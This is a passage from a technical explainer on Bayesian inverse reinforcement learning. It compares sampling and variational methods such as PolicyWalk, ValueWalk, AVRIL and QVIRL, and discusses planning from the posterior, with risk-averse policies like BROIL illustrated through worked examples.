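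Suppose the sampler is at the kitchen's usual reward function, with 10 for the rack and 0 elsewhere, and δ is 0.5. It proposes a reward of 0.5 for being at the stove. This raises the stove's value from 8.1 to 8.6, so the first step of the long way is now worth 7.74. Entering the gap is still worth 8.1, so the old policy remains optimal and the program doesn't replan. If the sampler accepts this proposal and then proposes a stove reward of 1, the first step of the long way becomes worth 8.19. The test in step 4 then fails, and the program replans. This changes only the action at the sink and takes one round.

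Step 5 makes the visits match the posterior, so a reward function twice as probable as its neighbour ends up with twice as many visits. Suppose the recording contains only the step from the sink into the gap, β is 1 and the prior is uniform. The softmax gives that step a probability of 0.692 if the stove is worth 0, 0.589 if it is worth 0.5 and 0.478 if it is worth 1. The sampler therefore accepts the first proposal, from 0 to 0.5, with probability 0.589/0.692 = 0.85, and the second, from 0.5 to 1, with probability 0.478/0.589 = 0.81. It often moves to a less probable reward function because it has to visit such functions to estimate how much less probable they are.

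The sampler can be slow because each sample is nearly a copy of the one before. In a room with 100 states, one step changes only one of the 100 rewards by δ, so the sampler may need a very large number of steps to get from one plausible explanation to a quite different one.

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian. They simulated two kinds of demonstrator. One learned its policy by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and they stopped it just short of the optimum. The other maximised its reward over slightly fewer steps ahead than it needed. With both demonstrators, the sampled posterior gave rewards closer to the true ones, and policies that lost less reward, than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. It did better even though the model wrongly assumed that the demonstrators chose actions by a softmax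 and that the rewards came from a uniform distribution.

The evidence that PolicyWalk samples the right distribution is weaker. For an MDP with 16 states, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" plots the sampled rewards of two states next to the rewards of generated MDPs in which the expert had produced the same trajectory. The two sets of points look alike, but this is a comparison by eye on one small problem.

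### What the fast-mixing theorem covers

A sampler is useful only if it converges to the posterior in a reasonable time. Statisticians call this convergence mixing. Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk mixes rapidly for a uniform prior, provided that the maximum reward Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. It then gets within an error ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps.

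The proof uses an earlier result by Applegate and Kannan about distributions whose logarithm is almost concave, meaning roughly that they have one broad peak and no deep valleys. If the logarithm falls short of concavity by at most b, the number of steps includes a factor of e²ᵇ. For a recording with as many steps as the room has states, Ramachandran and Amir show that

b ≤ 2βN Rmax / (1 − γ)

If Rmax stays fixed, the bound on the number of steps therefore grows exponentially with N. With 100 states, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the exponential factor is e⁴⁰⁰⁰. Setting Rmax to 1/N cancels the N in the exponent and makes the factor constant, so O-notation omits it. With the same β and γ, however, that constant is still e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

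Shrinking the rewards to meet the condition on Rmax changes the posterior, because the likelihood depends on β times the Q*-values. Ramachandran and Amir say that the condition "is not really a restriction", since one can sample with tiny rewards, compute their mean and multiply it by a constant without changing the optimal policy. But if β stays fixed, shrinking the rewards amounts to assuming a far less reliable person. With 1,000 states and Rmax = 1/1,000, the Q*-values of two actions can differ by at most 0.02, so the modeled person takes the better of two actions at most 50.5% of the time.

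In the corridor, N is 5, so the goal's reward would be 0.2 instead of 10. After watching the person walk two steps right into cell 5, the robot would give that goal a probability of 0.517, down from 0.965. Multiplying the rewards by 50 afterwards doesn't restore the lost confidence. The average reward would still slightly favor the correct goal, and a policy planned from it might be good, but the sampler would need far more samples to distinguish that small difference from noise. Raising β by the same factor would compensate, and b would then grow with N again.

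The theorem therefore guarantees fast sampling when the demonstrations hardly affect the posterior. PolicyWalk could also be fast in other cases, because the theorem gives only an upper limit. Chan and van der Schaar object more mildly that even a bound of order N² soon becomes useless in large state spaces and doesn't apply to infinite ones.

Informative likelihoods cause trouble in practice. Topper and colleagues found that when β was large, their search could get stuck and the prior had no influence on it. They raised the likelihood ratio, but not the prior ratio, to the power 1/T, where T is a "temperature". If a proposal's likelihood is e²⁰ times lower than that of the current reward, the sampler would almost never accept it without this change. At T = 10 the factor shrinks to e², about 7. This helps a search for the best single explanation, which was their aim, but while T is above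 1 the sampler's visits no longer follow the posterior.

### Likelihoods that need no planning

One way to avoid the planning is to estimate the likelihood from other people's behaviour. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, assume that the robot has recordings from several training tasks whose rewards it already knows. Their estimate of the likelihood is

P(s,a | R) ≈ Σ wⱼ(R) K((s,a), (sⱼ,aⱼ))

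where the sum is over all recorded steps in the training tasks. K is large if the training step resembles the new one, and the weight wⱼ(R) is large if the reward in that training task resembles the candidate R. A step is therefore likely under R if people with similar rewards did similar things in similar situations. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation. The formula contains no Q*-values, so a sampler can try a new reward without solving anything.

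Mandyam and colleagues proved that the posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the right behaviour as the number of training tasks and the number of new demonstrations both grow without limit. The proof requires training rewards that cover the whole space of possible rewards, and it does not establish how fast the posterior concentrates. A household robot would need recordings of many people with many different aims, each labelled with that person's reward function.

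Poor coverage of the possible rewards is a serious problem when there are few training tasks. With the Gaussian kernels that Mandyam and colleagues use, anything the training reward functions have in common cancels out of the weights. If every training task gives the stove a reward of zero, the estimated likelihood doesn't depend on the reward a candidate gives the stove. On a 5 by 5 grid, they used three training tasks and tried to infer 25 rewards, one per square. Three reward functions can differ along at most two directions, so the demonstrations could inform at most two of the 25 dimensions. The average inferred reward was highest in the correct corner but wrong in several other squares. Mandyam and colleagues attribute these errors to kernel density estimates performing poorly when there are many parameters.

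They got better results by describing rewards with a few features. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, a neural network compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features, and the program trained on four tasks. With fewer than 1,000 recorded steps from the new task, the inferred rewards led to policies that lost about as little reward as those from AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's method, or less. The formula also estimates the probability of the state and the action together, whereas the softmax gives the probability of the action once the person is in that state. As a result, if a person happens to start near the stove, the formula counts that as evidence about their aims before they do anything.

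Another way to avoid planning is to use ranked demonstrations, as in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020). Its method, Bayesian REX, assumes that someone prefers trajectory j to trajectory i with probability exp(βRⱼ)/(exp(βRᵢ) + exp(βRⱼ)), where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards along the two trajectories. Checking a candidate reward then only requires adding up the rewards along each trajectory. A neural network trained beforehand reduces each video game screen to 64 features, so the sampler has to infer only 64 weights. With 12 ranked demonstrations, which make 66 pairs, it drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. One sample from ordinary Bayesian IRL took more than ten hours on a graphics processor. The learned policies beat the best demonstration on all five Atari games tested. In Breakout, the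 best demonstration scored 32 and the policy averaged 391. However, on small grids, with more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings from a person, ordinary Bayesian IRL did significantly better. *MAVRL* (2026) continues this line of work with several types of feedback, multiplying together one likelihood for each type.

### Sampling Q-values and working backwards

It takes a lot of work to get from a reward function to its Q*-values, but very little to go the other way. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

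R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′) max Q*(s′,a′)

The reward here may depend on the action as well as the state. If the robot has the Q*-values, it can compute the reward with one subtraction per action. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) used this in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to build a sampler called ValueWalk. The sampler proposes Q*-values, uses them directly in the softmax to get the likelihood, and computes the corresponding rewards to find their prior probability.

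When rewards depend only on the state, ValueWalk proposes one value per state. Suppose it proposes 10 for the rack, 9 for the gap and the fridge, 9.1 for the stove and 8.19 for the sink. The best next state from the stove is the fridge, so the stove's reward is 9.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 1. The best next state from the sink is the stove, so the sink's reward is 8.19 − 0.9 × 9.1 = 0. This is the reward function that made PolicyWalk replan, and ValueWalk computes it without planning.

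A small region in the space of Q-values corresponds to a region of rewards with a different volume, so the prior has to include a correction factor, the determinant of the matrix that converts Q-values into rewards. The determinant changes only when the optimal policy does, so the program can store it between steps. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference in practice.

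Working backwards also makes it easy to compute the slope of the posterior. ValueWalk uses this slope in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that proposes distant but still plausible points instead of neighbours on a grid. To separate the effect of working backwards from that of the sampling method, Bajgar and colleagues also gave PolicyWalk a Hamiltonian sampler. They measured the seconds each program took per "effective" sample, a measure that adjusts for near-copies containing less information than independent samples.

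| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian sampler | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, the better sampler made PolicyWalk about 13 times as fast, and working from Q-values gave a further 24-fold speedup. A thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk 68 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods' sample distributions on the smallest grid and found no significant difference.

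ValueWalk's samples also show that a reward posterior can have an odd shape. On the nine-state grid, the expert avoids a hazard and walks to a corner where the task ends. The expert may be going there most obviously because the corner has a positive reward, but possibly to escape from unpleasant squares. Some samples give the corner a mildly negative reward, always together with negative rewards elsewhere. The distribution for the hazard's reward is strongly skewed. Any method that describes each state's reward by a separate bell curve will miss the connections between rewards.

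For tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the weights of a small neural network that computes Q-values. It reached nearly expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL on three standard simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. However, it took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

### Approximating the posterior with AVRIL

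AVRIL is fast because it uses variational inference instead of sampling. Variational inference adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The standard objective favours distributions that make the recording likely and subtracts a penalty for differing from the prior. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

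Chan and van der Schaar train two neural networks together. The reward network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward at each state, or each state and action, and so describes a Gaussian q. The Q-network outputs one set of Q-values. For each recorded step from (s,a) to (s′,a′), they maximise

log P(a | s) − KL(q, prior) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′))

P(a | s) is the softmax of the Q-network's output. The expression Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′) is the reward that the Q-values imply at that step, and the last term makes this reward plausible under the reward network. Only this term connects the two networks, and the weight λ determines how strongly.

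AVRIL needs neither a model of the environment nor practice in it, which suits medicine. Chan and van der Schaar used it on intensive care records to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and, in one version of the task, whether they would also give antibiotics. It matched the recorded decisions more accurately than the other methods they tried. For an otherwise average patient, the inferred reward for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell below average, as one would hope.

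But Q-values belong to one particular reward function, so a single Q-network can't represent a whole distribution of rewards. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call this step "theoretically suspect". One consequence is that the robot's confidence can depend on λ, a setting the designer chose, and not on how much it has watched. Suppose the prior for a reward has mean 0 and variance 1, and the Q-network implies a reward of exactly 0 at a recorded step. The terms that involve the variance v are then −v/2 + (1 − λ)(ln v)/2, which is largest at v = 1 − λ. At λ = 0 the variance is the same as in the prior, and at λ = 1 it drops to zero. Each further recorded step adds both terms in the same proportion, so the number of steps doesn't change this result.

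Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found this sensitivity in tests on a nine-state grid, reported in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They gave AVRIL the transition probabilities, which the original version doesn't use. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the reward was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where the correct figure was between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to almost zero in eight states, and lowering λ to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

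On a small grid, Chan and van der Schaar found that AVRIL's uncertainty was highest in the squares the demonstrator hadn't visited. But to decide when to ask for help, a robot needs an estimate of how large its uncertainty is, as well as where it is highest. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports trying a variational method for choosing further demonstrations and dropping it because its uncertainty estimates were unreliable. The paper's experiments used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead.

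### A distribution over Q-values

QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in August 2026, combines ValueWalk's approach with the speed of variational inference. It keeps a distribution over Q*-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it.

A neural network, the encoder, takes a state and an action and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the Q*-value, along with an embedding e, a short list of numbers that places the state and action in an abstract space. The covariance between any two Q*-values is

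σ σ′ k(e, e′)

where k is 1 if the two embeddings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Training can thus make two Q*-values rise and fall together by placing their embeddings close to each other.

The covariance is essential because the softmax depends only on differences between Q*-values. A robot might be very unsure of the value of entering the gap but quite sure that it is better than going past the stove. If the two values each have a standard deviation of 5 and their correlation is 0.98, the standard deviation of their difference is only 1. With no correlation, it would be about 7.

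To get the reward, QVIRL subtracts the discounted value of the best next action, as ValueWalk does. The difficulty is that each of these values is now a Gaussian, and the maximum of several Gaussians isn't one. In 1961, Charles Clark published exact formulas for the mean and variance of the maximum of two. The mean is

μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν)

where ω is the standard deviation of the difference between the two values, ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. QVIRL replaces the maximum with a Gaussian that has this mean and the matching variance. It then takes the maximum of the result and the third action, and continues until it has included every action.

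Suppose the two actions at the sink have means of 8.1 and 7.29, each with a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation. Clark's formula gives the better of them a mean of 8.35 and a standard deviation of 0.86. The mean is higher than 8.1 because the long way may turn out to be worth more, in which case the person would take it. Bajgar and colleagues also tried using the action with the highest mean, which would give 8.1 here. They found that this works well in most cases and recommend starting with it when implementing the method.

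Approximating the maximum makes the reward a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so the reward is Gaussian too. The program can use a formula to compute the distance between the reward's distribution and a Gaussian prior.

The likelihood needs another approximation, since the softmax has to be averaged over all the Q*-values that QVIRL considers possible. For two actions whose means differ by Δ, the program uses

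P(a | s) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)))

where v is the variance of the difference. If v is zero, this is the ordinary softmax, so someone with β = 5 enters the gap 98% of the time, as before. With v = 1, the probability falls to 80%.

The training loss has two parts:

loss = −Σ log P(a | s) + KL(reward distribution, prior)

The sum is over the recorded steps. The first part falls when the encoder makes the person's actions likely, and the second falls when the implied rewards stay close to the prior. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder to reduce the total, without any planning. On a grid, the second part covers every state and action, including those the person never visited. On continuous tasks, the program evaluates it on batches of states, preferably including some away from the demonstrations. QVIRL still needs a constant λ to weight the second part on these tasks, although Bajgar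 and colleagues report that the method is robust to the choice of λ.

QVIRL's loss takes the logarithm of an average, separately for each action, whereas the standard variational objective averages the logarithm of the likelihood. No theorem guarantees that minimising this loss brings the result close to the posterior, so the case for QVIRL depends on tests.

### How accurate QVIRL's uncertainty is

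Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random grids of 64 squares, each with five demonstrations of five steps, and drew 5,000 samples per grid with ValueWalk as a reference. If a method's uncertainty is right, its 90% intervals should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it 90.1% of the time and ValueWalk's 88.8%. Bajgar and colleagues had tuned AVRIL's λ on ten other grids, but its intervals still contained the true reward only 52.1% of the time, so a robot using AVRIL would be wrong almost half the time when it was 90% sure.

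These figures are weaker evidence for QVIRL than they seem, because the true rewards came from the same distribution that the methods used as a prior. A program that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also reach 90%. Two other measures are more informative. The first is the average distance that a method's probability would have to move to match ValueWalk's samples, which was 0.49 for QVIRL and 1.70 for AVRIL. The second is the logarithm of the probability density that a method gives to the true reward, which averaged −2.44 for QVIRL, −2.43 for ValueWalk and −7.57 for AVRIL.

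The prior alone would score about −2.52 on that last measure. At most 25 of the 64 squares appeared in the demonstrations, and even ValueWalk learned little about the reward of a typical square. AVRIL did far worse than the prior. QVIRL did learn what the demonstrations showed about behaviour, since a policy planned from its average reward did almost as well as one planned from ValueWalk's. Its uncertainty estimates were also good enough for choosing useful new demonstrations.

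In all of these tests, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the β that had generated the demonstrations. In a separate experiment, they supplied wrong values. With a single demonstration, the program predicted the expert's best action most accurately when β was too low, meaning that it assumed a less reliable expert than the real one. With 15 demonstrations, having the correct β mattered more, and guessing slightly too low was still safer than guessing too high.

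QVIRL learns from raw pixels in a way no earlier Bayesian IRL method had. Bajgar and colleagues trained it on 20 recorded games each of Pong and Space Invaders, with four successive greyscale screens as the state. They compared it with behaviour cloning, AVRIL and IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single Q-function. They measured each method's game scores and the log-likelihood it assigned to an expert's actions in games it hadn't trained on.

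| Method | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn and predicted the expert's actions much better than any other method. Its probabilities still look overconfident. Both games have six actions, so if these log-likelihoods are averages per action, as in the paper's other tests, guessing uniformly would score −1.79 and beat every method in the table. QVIRL was well calibrated on small grids but evidently isn't on Atari, where no sampler is fast enough to supply a reference posterior for checking the rewards.

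The prior also took a lot of manual work. To decide which screens should have similar rewards, Bajgar and colleagues combined four measures of similarity, including one that compares small patches of the image and another that compares how those patches move. They weighted the measures separately for each game and described by hand what each action does. A kitchen robot with a camera would need a similar prior designed for mugs and racks.

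## From the posterior to a policy

A robot that has sampled 1,000 reward functions from the posterior can follow only one policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved in 2007 that the policy with the highest average value over the posterior is the optimal policy for the average reward function. The robot can therefore average the samples and plan once, instead of planning a policy for each sample.

### Planning for the average reward

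The proof relies on the same fact that saves PolicyWalk some planning: the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. If Pπ is the matrix of transition probabilities under policy π and R is the vector of rewards, the values of the states are

Vπ(R) = (I − γPπ)⁻¹R

The row of (I − γPπ)⁻¹ for starting state s lists the expected discounted visits to every state. Call this row n(s,π). The visits depend on the policy and the room but not on the reward, so n(s,π) stays the same when we average over the posterior:

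E[Vπ(s,R)] = E[n(s,π) · R] = n(s,π) · E[R] = Vπ(s, E[R])

The left side is the average value of π over the rewards the robot considers possible, and the right side is its value in an ordinary MDP whose reward function is the posterior mean. Every such MDP has a policy that is best from every state, so that policy also maximises the left side in every state.

The regret of a policy π from state s is V*(s,R) − Vπ(s,R), where V* is the value of the best policy for R. The average of V* is the same whatever the robot does, so the policy that maximises the average of Vπ also minimises the average regret.

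In the corridor with two possible goals, the probability that the goal was cell 5 was 0.847 after the person's first step right. Suppose the robot now starts from cell 3 and the task ends when it reaches either end. Walking right is worth 9 if the goal is cell 5 and nothing if it is cell 1, so its expected value is 7.62. The mean reward function gives 8.47 for reaching cell 5 and 1.53 for reaching cell 1, so walking right has the same value under it, 0.9 × 8.47 = 7.62. A robot that knew the goal would always get 9, so the average regret is 1.38, the lowest any policy can achieve without more information.

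The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities are the same for every candidate reward and that the robot learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. Researchers who model a person and a robot as players in one game apply the theorem to the stage after the person has finished teaching.

### The mean or the most probable reward

A robot could instead plan for the single most probable reward function, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Ramachandran and Amir advised against this because a reward posterior usually has several peaks, and the highest may contain little of the probability. Suppose the posterior for the reward of a floor tile spreads a probability of 0.2 evenly between 1.9 and 2.1, and the remaining 0.8 evenly between −10 and 0. The density is 1 on the narrow peak and 0.08 on the wide one. The MAP estimate is therefore about 2, although the reward is probably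 negative and its mean is −3.6.

Choi and Kim argued the opposite using a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the best policy is to try to move right everywhere. They gave the program a demonstration of the best action in every state and priors centred on the true rewards. The policy planned from the posterior mean still chose the return action at the left end, while the MAP policy was correct. With a uniform prior, the mean policy was wrong in two states.

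The mean policy is correct by the theorem's standard. If a failed move at the end of the chain leaves the person in place, the correct action at the left end has a value only 0.11 higher than the alternative. Someone with β = 1 would choose it 53% of the time, so seeing it once is very weak evidence about the reward. A designer who knows that the person never errs should raise β. As β grows, the posterior concentrates on rewards that make the demonstrated actions optimal. If the demonstration covers every state, those rewards satisfy Ng and Russell's linear inequalities, and so does any average of them. In the limit, the posterior mean therefore agrees with the demonstration.

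Choi and Kim's experiments mostly favour the MAP estimate. The two researchers compared it with the sampled mean on eight grid problems, using the same prior and likelihood for both, and the MAP policies lost less value in seven. With 36 reward weights and the true prior, the MAP policy fell short of the best possible value by 0.16 and the mean policy by 2.21. In the one problem where the mean policy did better, it fell short by 0.35 and the MAP policy by 1.63. The mean also gave more accurate reward weights than the MAP estimate in all four problems with a uniform prior.

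On a simulated racetrack, the mean did clearly worse than the MAP estimate. An expert who liked driving fast reached the finish in 20 steps on average, the MAP policy in 25 and the mean policy in 33. The mean policy was slower because it spent longer collecting the reward for speed. Both methods overestimated that reward, with a MAP estimate of 0.29 and a mean of 0.32 against a true value of 0.10.

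Some of the mean's losses may come from the sampler rather than the choice of estimate. Choi and Kim found that sampling took far longer to converge than their search for the MAP reward, and they have no results for the mean on their largest problems. Anyone who can't run a sampler long enough may do better with the MAP estimate, even though the exact mean is better in theory.

### Where the theorem fails

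Ramachandran and Amir stated that the policy for the mean reward minimises the expected p-norm of the vector of regrets from all starting states "for all p". Their proof shows that this policy minimises the average regret from each state, and therefore also the sum of these averages. This covers p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the regrets if none is negative. The claim is false for p = 2, the Euclidean norm, because the square root of the sum of squared regrets doesn't split into one term per state.

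For example, a robot starts at either the sink or the table and can take a mug from there to the rack or the shelf. The person is equally likely to want all mugs on the rack or all mugs on the shelf, and a mug in the right place is worth 1. Whatever the person wants, the robot also gets a bonus of 0.1 for going from the sink to the rack or from the table to the shelf.

The rack and the shelf have the same mean reward, so the bonuses determine where the robot goes. The policy for the mean reward sends the robot from the sink to the rack and from the table to the shelf. The alternative is to send it to the rack from both starts.

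| Policy | Regrets from sink and table if the person wants the rack | Regrets if the person wants the shelf | Expected sum | Expected Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink to rack, table to shelf | 0 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both to rack | 0 and 0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The policy for the mean reward has the smaller expected sum but the larger expected Euclidean norm. The problem remains even when the bonuses are almost zero, and the same example works for any p above 1 if they are small enough. Under the Euclidean norm, two regrets of 1 count as 1.41 if they occur under the same reward function but as 2 if they occur under different ones. The norm therefore favours policies that fail everywhere at once, which a cautious designer is unlikely to want.

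The error has few practical consequences because researchers usually measure the sum or an average. Ramachandran and Amir used the sum in their experiments, as did Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis. The latter pair pointed out that the sum is proportional to the expected loss when every starting state is equally likely. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) defines Bayesian regret as regret averaged over both the posterior and the starting states, and the theorem holds exactly for that measure.

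### What the average hides

Suppose the robot's shortest route crosses a tile whose reward is +2 with probability 0.9 (perhaps it's a rubber mat) and −10 with probability 0.1 (perhaps it's a wet patch the person always steps around). The mean reward is 0.8, so the robot crosses if going around is worth 0.

Crossing repeatedly doesn't even out the risk, because the tiles are all good or all bad. If the robot crosses ten such tiles, it gets either +20 or −100, ignoring discounting. If each tile were good or bad independently of the others, the robot could expect some gains to offset the losses.

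A simple way to make a robot cautious is to penalise uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues tried this on a small grid where only one tile's reward was unknown and the single demonstration was consistent with either crossing that tile or going round it. Under the mean reward, crossing had a Q-value of 8.0 and going round had 5.2. When they maximised the mean minus two standard deviations instead, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the robot went round. However, the standard deviation also grows when a tile might be unexpectedly good, so this rule can penalise a route because its reward might be high.

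Two measures from finance describe only the bad outcomes. The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the highest value that the outcome reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst 1 − α of the distribution. With α = 0.9, the tile's VaR is +2, because the robot gets at least +2 with probability 0.9. Its CVaR is −10, because the worst tenth consists entirely of the bad case. If the bad case were −1,000, the VaR would still be +2, but the CVaR would be −1,000. With α = 0.8, half of the worst fifth is −10 and half is +2, so the CVaR is −4.

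*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that CVaR averages the left tail when the quantity is a reward and the right tail when it is a loss. Papers also differ in how they label the tail, with some calling the worst tenth "level 0.1" and others "level 0.9".

### Bounding the regret of a policy

Brown and Niekum used VaR to check a policy before a robot follows it. Their example in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. The hospital would want a bound on how much worse the robot's policy could be than the best one. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

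The method takes N sampled reward functions and computes the policy's regret under each. Regret is a loss, so the bad outcomes are now the large ones. Brown and Niekum sort the regrets from smallest to largest and take the one in position

k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½

rounded up, where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the 950th regret would be a plain estimate of the VaR. The formula gives the 961st, and the extra 11 places allow for the luck of the draw. The formula treats the samples as independent, though, which PolicyWalk's are not, so 11 extra places may be too few.

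Regret also needs a fixed scale, because doubling all the rewards doubles the regret without changing which policy is best. Brown and Niekum assume the reward is a weighted sum of features and make the absolute values of the weights add up to one.

They tested the bound on 200 random grids, using policies learned with Abbeel and Ng's method. At α = 0.95, the bound exceeded the true regret by an average of 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. The bound was at least as high as the true regret in 98% of cases. An earlier theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire was never too low, but it exceeded the true regret by 143 after one demonstration. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to become as tight as the new bound was after one.

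A driving simulation shows why it helps to consider only plausible rewards. The demonstration was 100 steps of safe driving with random lane changes. Brown and Niekum used it to compare three policies: a safe one that prefers the right lane, one that ignores other cars, and one that tries to hit them. They also computed a worst-case bound that allows any reward function, however implausible, and is based on the feature on which the policy differs most from the demonstration.

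| Policy | Collisions | Bound on VaR of regret | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy spends much more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, and the bound allows for a reward function that depends only on lanes. The posterior gives such a reward little probability, since it would make the demonstrator's careful avoidance of other cars a coincidence.

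However, the 95% confidence covers only sampling error, so the bound can be wrong if the posterior is wrong. On another set of grids, the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. When Brown and Niekum set β to 50, which assumes a far more reliable demonstrator, the bounds were often below the true regret. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds.

### Choosing a cautious policy

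Checking a policy's VaR is much easier than finding the policy with the best VaR, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Brown and Niekum changed the action in one state at a time for as long as this lowered the VaR of the regret, and this worked on a small grid.

CVaR is easier to optimise. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced a method called BROIL, which maximises

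λ E[ψ(π,R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR[ψ(π,R)]

where ψ(π,R) is how well policy π does under reward R. The weight λ sets the balance between average and worst-case performance. At λ = 1, BROIL returns the policy for the mean reward. At λ = 0, it considers only the bad tail, which can make a robot useless. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. For the tile, with α = 0.9, the robot crosses only if 0.8λ − 10(1 − λ) is positive, which requires λ to be above about 0.93.

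BROIL uses the same linearity as the 2007 theorem. Instead of choosing a policy directly, it chooses the expected discounted number of times u(s,a) that the robot will take each action in each state. The program requires these numbers to be consistent: the visits to a state must equal its starting probability plus γ times the arrivals from other states and from itself. The value of the policy under any sampled reward is then a weighted sum of the u(s,a). CVaR can be written in a form that suits such sums:

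CVaR(X) = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }

For the tile at α = 0.8 and σ = 2, the expected shortfall below σ is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so the formula gives 2 − 1.2/0.2 = −4, as before. The problem is now linear or piecewise linear, so a standard linear programming solver can find the exact optimum. Once the samples are available, solving a problem with thousands of states takes a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Dividing each u(s,a) by the total for state s then gives the policy.

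The resulting policy may be random. If the rack and the shelf are equally likely to be the right place and a correct delivery is worth 1, always choosing the rack has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.95. Flipping a coin is worth 0.5 on average whichever place the person wants, so its CVaR is 0.5 and BROIL selects it for any λ below 1. But the coin doesn't make the mug more likely to end up in the right place. BROIL protects against uncertainty about the reward, but it averages over the randomness in the robot's choices and surroundings.

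Brown and colleagues applied BROIL to a factory that must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Leaving a part alone is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive. The policy optimized for the mean reward never replaced any parts. At λ = 0, the policy sometimes replaced parts in the second and third of four stages of ageing, and always replaced them in the fourth.

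They also tested it on a grid of red and white cells, with a single demonstration that avoided red but left unclear how bad red was. The policy for the mean reward took a short cut through the red cells. The cautious policy's behaviour depended on ψ. When ψ was the policy's value minus the demonstrator's, BROIL at λ = 0 avoided red completely, because the demonstrator had visited only white cells and a policy that crossed red would do much worse than the demonstrator under any reward that made red costly. When ψ was the policy's value alone, BROIL still took a short cut through one red cell, since white cells might be costly too and the detour crossed more of them. A designer who wants a "risk-averse" robot therefore has to specify how to measure loss. Brown and colleagues warn that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety and that its policies may not match people's intuitions about safe behaviour.

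*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to continuous states and unknown transition probabilities by gradually improving the policy to optimise the same objective. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) replaces BROIL's CVaR with VaR and guards against errors in the distribution over rewards.

### Mean and cautious policies compared

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy on the 100 random grids they had used to test QVIRL's uncertainty. For each inference method, they planned one policy for the mean reward and another that maximised CVaR over the worst tenth of the method's own posterior. They scored every policy under the true reward and under ValueWalk's posterior. On their scale, a random policy gets 0 under the true reward and the optimal policy gets 100.

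| Policy | True reward | Average over posterior | Worst tenth of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
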